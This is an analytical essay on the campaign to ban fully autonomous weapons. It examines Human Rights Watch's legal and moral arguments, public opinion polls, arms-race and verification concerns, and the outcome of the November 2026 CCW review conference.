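In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the Martens Clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. Yet the court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful if a state's survival were at stake. If the clause did not settle that question, it is unlikely to make autonomous weapons unlawful by itself.

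Human Rights Watch leaves the question open and says the clause at least gives states factors to consider. Docherty (2018), in *Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, told the CCW that the clause creates "a legal obligation for states to consider moral implications" of new technology. A government could meet that obligation and still decide to build the weapon. Wareham had been blunter in Moscow, where she said fully autonomous weapons "run contrary to" humanity and public conscience, which the clause enshrines, although she admitted that public conscience has no settled definition.

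### Humanity and compassion

Human Rights Watch derives two duties from the principles of humanity. The first is to treat others humanely, which it says requires compassion as a motive, and legal and ethical judgment to find the least harmful course. It cites the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, who reviewed attempts to program ethics into robots and found that they worked only in constrained environments. The second duty is to respect human life and dignity. The organisation supplements its dignity argument with the claim that most people have an innate resistance to killing, which a machine would lack. Its evidence is a book by a retired US Army Ranger, who wrote that soldiers in many circumstances "will die before they can overcome it".

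The argument is weakest where it moves from humane treatment to compassion. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which Human Rights Watch cites, protects people who are out of the fight, such as prisoners and the wounded. It governs how soldiers treat these people, whatever the soldiers feel. IHL also does not require a gunner to feel compassion for the enemy troops he is shelling.

Compassion still matters in practice because it sometimes stops a soldier from shooting when the law would allow it. Human Rights Watch concedes Arkin's point about fear and anger, but neither side offers numbers on whether the loss of compassion would outweigh the benefit to armies of removing those emotions.

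### What the polls found

To assess public conscience, Human Rights Watch follows the jurist Theodor Meron and looks at the opinions of both the public and governments. Its evidence about the public begins with polls from 2013, 2015 and 2017. The market research company Ipsos repeated its poll in December 2018 and again in December 2020. Human Rights Watch reported on these polls in *Poll shows strong opposition killer robots* (2019) and *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021).

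| Poll | People asked | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Charli Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 Americans | 55% |
| Open Roboethics initiative, 2015 | More than 1,000 people from 54 countries | 56% |
| Ipsos, 2017 | 11,500 people in 25 countries | 56% |
| Ipsos, December 2018 | People in 26 countries | 61% |
| Ipsos, December 2020 | People in 28 countries | 62% |

In the last poll, which the campaign commissioned, 21% supported using the weapons and 17% were unsure. Carpenter, an American political scientist, found even stronger opposition among active-duty military personnel, at 73%. A 2018 Belgian poll asked directly about a ban on developing, producing and using the weapons, and 60% of respondents wanted their government to support one, while 23% were against it.

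On average, a majority opposed the weapons in every poll, but opinion differed widely between countries. In 2017, 69% of Russians were opposed, while 60% of Indians and 47% of Chinese respondents were in favour, which Human Rights Watch mentions only in a footnote. The trend is also less clear than Wareham suggested when she said of the December 2018 poll that "public expectations are rising". Ipsos had added countries since 2017, which may explain some of the increase in opposition between the two polls, and opposition rose by only one point over the next two years.

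Human Rights Watch gives more weight to experts, who have thought about the subject for longer. By mid-2018 more than 3,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed a 2015 letter calling for a ban. More than 160 religious leaders and more than 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners had signed similar appeals. The signatures show that many informed people object, but not what proportion of experts do, because those who disagreed had no opposing letter to sign. Two of the organisations behind the Nobel appeal also sat on the campaign's steering committee.

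A newer survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), asked 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 to rate six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). In every country, the lowest average rating went to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but that rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. It was 4.15 in Germany and 4.65 in Italy.

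The same respondents overwhelmingly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 6.13 in Britain, 6.17 in Germany and 6.14 in Italy. They apparently endorse the principle but tolerate a system that seems to break it. The wording may explain part of this, because "defence system" sounds protective and "enemy units" could mean vehicles. Nearly a quarter of the British and German respondents also gave the system no rating. Still, a poll that asked only about the principle, which the campaign might quote, would make opposition to actual weapons look firmer than it is.

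### How far opinion depends on context

In 2016 Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published an experiment that tested how firm the opposition was. He put a version of Carpenter's question to a convenience sample of Americans, and 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support was higher among other respondents, who first read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. He concluded that it was "too early" to say that the weapons violated public conscience.

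Carpenter replied in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She mainly objected that Horowitz had measured expediency, because his scenarios gave people practical reasons to accept the weapons and never mentioned dead civilians or machines out of control. She compared his experiment to asking people about torture after telling them that it works. In her own survey, she had asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Most supporters wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles.

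In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) answered that he had left out unfavourable scenarios because Carpenter had already established that people were opposed, and he wanted to find the limits of their opposition. He added that most people know little about the subject, so how politicians and campaigners present it will shape public opinion. He argued that anyone who claims to speak for humanity's conscience should have to meet a high standard of proof.

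Carpenter is right that conscience differs from convenience, but her objection does not apply to a later experiment that varied the danger to civilians. In 2022, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. A commander could attack a suspected training camp with a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. When given no information about errors, only 7% of respondents preferred the autonomous drone. Among those told that it was slightly less likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing it were about ten times as high as among those told that the two drones were equally risky. A bigger advantage made little further difference.

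Sparing civilians is a moral reason, so self-interest cannot explain this shift in opinion. A separate group of Americans, given no figures, guessed that the autonomous drone had a 55% risk of misidentifying its target, against 37% for the piloted one. Much of the opposition may therefore rest on a belief about accuracy that could be false. However, respondents had to choose between two drones, so those who picked the more accurate one did not necessarily accept that armies should own it.

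The results on dignity fit poorly with Wareham's argument. In another survey by the same researchers, 71% of respondents saw no difference in dignity between death by an autonomous drone and death by a piloted one. Yet 41% thought it less ethical for the computer program to do the killing, and one participant in the main experiment explained, "Humans have compassion, computers don't." Many people seem to share her unease without describing it as a matter of dignity. Those most concerned about dignity were generally less willing to choose the autonomous drone, but many chose it anyway when it was the more accurate weapon.

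Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* describes a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks changed opinion in much the same way in all four countries, though Chinese respondents were the most supportive of the weapons overall. In *Morally opposed*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) found that moral conviction about the weapons was common, but that some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians.

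If this evidence shows any dictate of public conscience, it may be closer to a ban that could be lifted only if the weapons were safer for civilians than to a permanent ban. That would support Arkin's moratorium at least as well as Wareham's ban. Human Rights Watch accepts that polls alone are insufficient, because the wording affects the answers and people may answer without moral reflection, which is one reason it also relies on governments.

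### Governments, and the step to a ban

*Heed the Call* counted 26 states in favour of a preemptive ban in 2018. In her 2020 survey of government positions, Wareham found that 30 of the 97 countries that had publicly stated their views supported one. Some of the 30 were not very committed. China wanted to prohibit only the use of the weapons, not their development or production, and Bolivia had commented once, in 2015. But the Non-Aligned Movement, with about 125 members, had called for a treaty containing "prohibitions and regulations", so support for some kind of new law was much wider than support for a ban.

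Most of the 97 countries considered human control, judgment or decision-making essential. Human Rights Watch counts this as further evidence for a ban, reasoning, as Wareham did in Moscow, that a duty of human control amounts to a ban. That may be true of a binding rule, but governments that call human control essential do not necessarily want a ban. According to Wareham's own entries, Bulgaria said that a human must make the ultimate decision to take a life, and Cambodia said much the same, but neither had supported a treaty. Australia thought a ban premature and argued that autonomous technology could help to avoid civilian casualties.

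Human Rights Watch nevertheless concludes that only a ban would satisfy the Martens Clause. It rejects a rule confining the weapons to places with few civilians, because these may still contain civilian property and enemy soldiers have dignity too. Like Goose, it expects the weapons to spread, including to owners with no respect for human life. It also argues that even limited use would conflict with the widespread public belief that the weapons are morally wrong.

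Only the argument about soldiers' dignity would rule out the weapons on principle even in a desert without civilians or their property. The other arguments depend on how armies behave, who acquires the weapons and what the public continues to believe. But the dignity argument does not apply to a system that shoots down missiles or unmanned aircraft, because it does not select people to kill. *Heed the Call* therefore proposes a wider ban than its strongest moral premise supports. Wareham's example from November 2020, a weapon whose sensors pick out people, fits that premise much better.

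## Arms races, proliferation and why the ban should come first

Wareham also makes a security argument about what governments would do to each other once some had fully autonomous weapons. It leads to the question of why the ban should be preemptive.

### The arms race

According to this argument, each power builds the weapons because a rival might. Wareham told SafeGround in 2020 that this was one of the main defences she heard in Washington. Think tanks and contractors there called the United States responsible and China irresponsible, and concluded that if China was investing, America had to invest too. She called this a "self perpetuating circle" that also included Russia. Goose made the same point in the 2015 essay that Human Rights Watch also published, quoting an open letter from that year in which AI researchers called an arms race "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed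 ahead.

An arms race can start even if nobody wants to go first. Wareham said the French defence industry's position was that it would not build a fully autonomous weapon but would build a system to defend against one. Such a defence probably has to react as fast as the attacker, so it is likely to be autonomous too, and a neighbouring country cannot easily tell whether the same software could also attack.

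Under that pressure, a government's assurance that it has "no plans" for the weapons is not very reliable, because its plans depend on what its rivals do. Goose reported that no state at the April 2015 CCW meeting said it was pursuing them, although the United States and Israel explicitly kept the option open.

Whether a treaty could stop the race depends on what the rivals want most. If each would prefer that neither had the weapons, a treaty can provide the reassurance they mainly need. Rivals who would each prefer to be the only one with the weapons have a reason to sign and then cheat, so a treaty between them works only if they can check on each other. The people Wareham described in Washington sound as if they would prefer that neither side had the weapons, since they say they are only responding to China. But Human Rights Watch wrote in its 2020 essay that the main developers were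 seeking a technological advantage, which would give them a reason to cheat.

### Wider ownership and easier wars

Goose also feared that the weapons would reach repressive governments and armed groups with little regard for the law. Wareham said that even the United States acknowledged that the weapons could be misused in the wrong hands, and she thought this misuse could include genocide.

NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) quotes Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risks, as saying that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even to make, unlike nuclear weapons. This makes them more likely to spread and harder for a treaty to stop. Wareham gave SafeGround the example of an armed group that fits an infrared sensor to an explosive device. She pointed out that this is an antipersonnel mine, which states have already banned, but the group in her example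 is building it anyway. A treaty could close the factories whose products armed groups buy, capture or copy, but it could do much less about a commercial drone running free software. Goose's claim that "only a preemptive international treaty" would prevent worldwide proliferation was too strong in 2015, and cheap drones have made it less plausible since.

He also argued that leaders would go to war more readily if they did not have to worry about losing soldiers. Piloted drones and cruise missiles already have this effect. Autonomy would add to it, because an army that does not need an operator for every drone can launch a much larger attack at the same small political risk. But armies see fewer dead soldiers as the main benefit of the weapons, and Wareham conceded that this was an attraction. She described the exchange as "short term gain for long term pain". Neither she nor Goose offered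 evidence of how far the fear of casualties restrains governments.

### When the machines fight each other

Wareham credited another warning to roboticists who approached the campaign in its early days. They asked what would happen when one side's autonomous system met one programmed by the other side. They feared the two would escalate in a way nobody could "dial back", which Wareham compared to stock market crashes caused by interacting algorithms.

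Two countries might each keep a swarm of armed drones patrolling a shared border. If one drone strayed across, the opposing swarm could treat it as an attack and fire, and the first swarm would fire back. Soon both could be striking the airfields the other side launched from. Each program would have worked as its designers intended. The designers could not have tested the two programs together, because neither country would show its code to an enemy.

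Trading firms also write programs without seeing their competitors' code, so the comparison is reasonable. But an exchange can suspend all trading and cancel mistaken trades, while no one has the authority to stop both armies and no one can cancel a strike, so the comparison understates the danger in that respect. It also overstates the danger in another, because trades take a fraction of a second, whereas drones have to fly to their targets and they run out of ammunition, so officers may have minutes to intervene. The risk is probably greatest where opposing forces are already close together.

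The argument also fits poorly with Wareham's own proposals. It applies most strongly to weapons that attack other weapons, including the automated defences that she exempted in 2020. The prohibition on targeting people that she called for in 2025 would not cover two swarms that shoot only at each other, although a general duty of human control would if the limits on time and area left someone able to call the drones back.

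### Four reasons to act early

Wareham and her colleagues have reasons for wanting a treaty before the weapons are in use. These are separate from the dangers of an arms race or a runaway battle, which would be grounds for a treaty at any time.

The reason Wareham gives most often for a preemptive ban comes from her own career. Mines had maimed or killed hundreds of thousands of people before states agreed to ban them in 1997. She told Collective 20 that she still felt guilty about those victims, and that working on killer robots gave her some hope because this time the campaign could act first. If a treaty works, adopting it earlier saves more people. But she also says that the number of mine victims has fallen steadily since 1997, and that cluster munitions have followed a similar course. States banned both weapons after armies had used them for decades, so her experience does not show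 that late action fails. The victims probably also helped persuade governments, and a preemptive campaign has no victims to point to.

As her second reason, Wareham asks governments that deny wanting the weapons, "what's your problem with a preemptive ban?" The question is effective in a debate, but these governments would lose the option of responding in kind if a rival built the weapons. A government that refuses to sign shows how much it values that option, and that "no plans" was never a promise. Wareham more or less said so herself when she told SafeGround that "we're playing with words".

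The third reason is that uncertainty about whether the weapons will be legal deters investment. Human Rights Watch wrote in a 2020 essay that "increasingly jittery" defence planners were reluctant to spend millions on systems that states might prohibit before anyone had built them. It cited a German industry association, whose members include the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, which called on its government in 2019 to work for a ban. Wareham had met the association and said it had concluded that the weapons were not worth having in the long run. The association's support is surprising, although arms companies may also like a treaty that binds their foreign competitors. The essay doesn't name any planner who withheld money or any programme that lost funding. Investors are also deterred only while a ban seems likely, and Wareham herself said that defence companies have to do what their governments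 tell them.

Goose gave the fourth reason, arguing that a ban stigmatises a weapon, so that even states outside the treaty follow its main rules for fear of condemnation. Wareham similarly told SafeGround that the number of members matters less than how committed they are and how clear the text is. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the mine treaty, after more than a decade as members, because of the threat from Russia. If governments that had already given up mines wanted them back when they feared an invasion, stigma alone is unlikely to restrain a government that never joined.

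### The ban on blinding lasers

Wareham and Goose both cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which states added to the CCW in 1995, as a precedent for banning a weapon before armies use it. Goose recounts that the United States and others opposed the protocol at first, but came to see that their armies would be better off if nobody had the weapons than if everybody did. Wareham told SafeGround that navies still use lasers against objects, but that nobody sees laser weapons designed to blind people permanently.

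The protocol on blinding lasers forbids states to use or transfer the weapons but not to develop or produce them, so it is a precedent for a weaker treaty than the one Wareham wants. She told Collective 20 that China had cited the laser ban as a model too. China's call for a ban on use alone is closer to that model than hers is.

Blinding lasers were also easy to give up, because all they did was cruelly blind enemy soldiers whom an army could lawfully shoot instead. Autonomy, by contrast, is useful in almost every kind of weapon. For example, a drone that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams radio signals, and one officer can launch many of them. Lack of demand may explain the absence of blinding lasers since 1995 as much as the ban does.

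The parallel is closer for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the laser protocol also left the technology alone and outlawed one way of using it on human beings. But an army that gave up autonomous attacks on infantry would give up far more than governments did in 1995.

### Precaution and the charge that a ban is premature

Goose acknowledged that nobody could prove either way whether engineers would solve the weapons' problems, so he appealed to the precautionary principle in international law, which allows states to act against a danger before they have scientific certainty about it.

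That principle is most useful when only one of the choices is dangerous. If Arkin is right that robots could spare civilians, a ban might also lead to deaths, and uncertainty alone would not favour either side. Goose's argument therefore depends on one mistake being harder to undo than the other. He says that failing to ban the weapons would be harder to undo, because once countries had developed them they would spread quickly and nobody could reverse the process. States could presumably relax a treaty they came to regret.

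The history of mines weakens his argument here. Armies owned enormous numbers of them, and governments still agreed to destroy their stocks. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a weapon, but Goose's ban would not stop that knowledge from spreading either. He would prohibit research only if it were useful solely for fully autonomous weapons or explicitly intended for them. Software that helps a delivery drone recognise a van would remain legal, and it would also help a drone that attacks vans.

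Opponents of a ban call it premature but rarely say when it would stop being so. If it is too early until the weapons exist and too late once armies depend on them, there may be no right time. The objection still has some merit, because in 2019 the campaign itself stopped calling for a simple ban and proposed a mixture of prohibitions and duties instead. A treaty from 2015 might therefore have contained rules that its own supporters soon wanted to rewrite.

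### Has it already happened?

The first widely reported case comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones the year before against retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said the drones could attack without a data link to an operator, so an army probably had such a weapon in the field. But the panel did not show that the drones had chosen their own targets on that occasion, and it did not identify anyone they had killed.

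The claims about later wars are broader but no better documented. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that campaigners say armies have tested or used killer robots in Ukraine and Gaza. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few instances but have not been widely deployed. NPR reported in the same week that people still controlled the drones in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, though very remotely and only "for now". In NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), some experts say the weapons are "just months away". Neither ABC News nor NPR identifies a particular autonomous attack.

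Part of this disagreement is about definitions. An operator may pick out a tank and let the drone steer itself for the last few hundred metres after jamming cuts the radio link. Some people would call that an autonomous strike, but Wareham's definition excludes it because a person chose the target. Film of the explosion would not show whether a person or the software made that choice. The proof is in the drone's records, which belong to the army that launched it.

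It is reasonable to think that someone has already used a fully autonomous weapon, but no public evidence proves a particular case, and such weapons do not seem to be in routine use yet. The harm from drones under human control is much better established. NPR cites a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. A treaty on autonomy would not prevent most of those deaths, whether it was adopted early or late.

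### Verification and the major powers

If outsiders cannot tell whether an autonomous attack has taken place, they will also struggle to tell whether a state is obeying a ban. Wareham told SafeGround that she often heard that a ban could not be verified and that no big country would join. She replied that people can always find reasons not to act, and that she preferred to work with those who were acting. Her reply does not answer the objection, though it may be good advice for a campaigner.

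She also recalled a German general who wanted an equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit factories and take samples. An inspector examining a drone would need its software, which the army could change the next day. The mine treaty has relied more on outside monitoring, including by the project that Wareham set up, but mines leave fragments and recognisable wounds. A treaty could require armies to record who approved each attack and on what information, which would help a later investigation but would not reveal a secret programme.

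Wareham admitted that it was "challenging" to argue for a treaty without the United States, Russia and China, but she did not think they could hold everyone else back. The mine treaty worked without any of the three, partly because so many smaller armies had used mines and stopped. In 2020, however, she named only those three countries, Israel and South Korea as leading developers of autonomous weapons. A treaty without them would have bound almost nobody who was building the weapons. As cheap drones put the technology within reach of more countries, a treaty among the others would achieve more, but it would not end the rivalry between the largest powers.

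That rivalry now extends to how militaries are organised. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*, reports that on 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. The command is still mostly a plan. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reports that Congress has to pass legislation, the target date is 1 October 2027, and the start-up money depends on a bill that may not pass. Its work would include drones with human operators, so the announcement does not prove that the United States is about to field fully autonomous weapons.

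But Hegseth justified the command by citing the lessons of Ukraine, and said he wanted "technological and military dominance" for decades. A government with that aim would want to be the only one with the weapons, and its rivals would not trust it to honor a ban without a way to verify compliance. Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) describes cheap autonomous systems as having "proved decisive in recent conflicts", whereas blinding lasers had no such record in 1995.

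Hegseth also announced new military job categories to give specialists in autonomy a career path. The announcement supports Wareham's case for acting early better than Goose's claim about irreversibility does. States can ban a weapon that armies already use, as they did with mines, but by then officers have built careers on it and companies have contracts to protect.

### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's review conference, held every five years, met from 16 to 21 November 2026. A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating a treaty.

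*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, but news reports agree on the outcome. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, while the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR. Over the week, the majority gave up one phrase after another. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still contained a call for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and an hour and a half later both had been removed.

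States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left its legal force undecided. A group of government experts is to report in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. The talks have survived, but the next stage also requires consensus, so Russia or the United States can block binding rules again.

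In 2020 Human Rights Watch predicted that calls for a ban treaty would soon become "too overwhelming for military powers to contain" in the CCW. Wareham told SafeGround the same year that "regulation is inevitable". Human Rights Watch was half right, because a majority did come to support negotiating binding rules, though not necessarily a ban. But the CCW decides by consensus, which allowed the military powers to hold back the majority for six more years.

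Wareham had also hoped to win over a "movable middle" of countries, including Germany, France and Britain. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that in 2026 Britain was among the states resisting binding rules, France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. The German government was therefore asking for less than the country's arms industry had requested in 2019.

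### Leaving the CCW

Wareham's long-standing answer to deadlock, as she told Collective 20, is that states can negotiate a treaty wherever they want. She said her earlier campaigns had done so in a football stadium in Dublin and a conference hall in Oslo. She told SafeGround that states could take two routes. The first is the UN General Assembly, which they used for the Arms Trade Treaty and the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. No single country has a veto there, but campaigners have less access, and governments can weaken the text and then not sign it. The second is for a group of willing states to set up its own process, which she thought should finish within 18 months, before the committed officials moved on to other jobs.

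Wareham said in 2020, with the following year's review conference in mind, that a failed review conference was often the moment to leave. Two review conferences have now passed without a treaty.

NPR reported that supporters of controls regarded the 2026 conference as the last best chance to agree on rules. When Collective 20 asked Wareham in 2020 whether it was already too late, she answered, "It's never too late!" Her experience with mines and cluster munitions supports her, but her answer undercuts Goose's claim that only a preemptive treaty can work. Unlike with a preemptive ban, supporters of a late treaty would also have to persuade armies to give up weapons they relied on.

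Either route needs a core group of governments willing to lead, and Wareham told SafeGround that no such group existed yet. The seven countries behind the 2026 proposal, including Wareham's own, are the obvious candidates. But a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries pressing for rules had softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. To start their own process, these countries would have to be willing to leave Geneva without an agreement.
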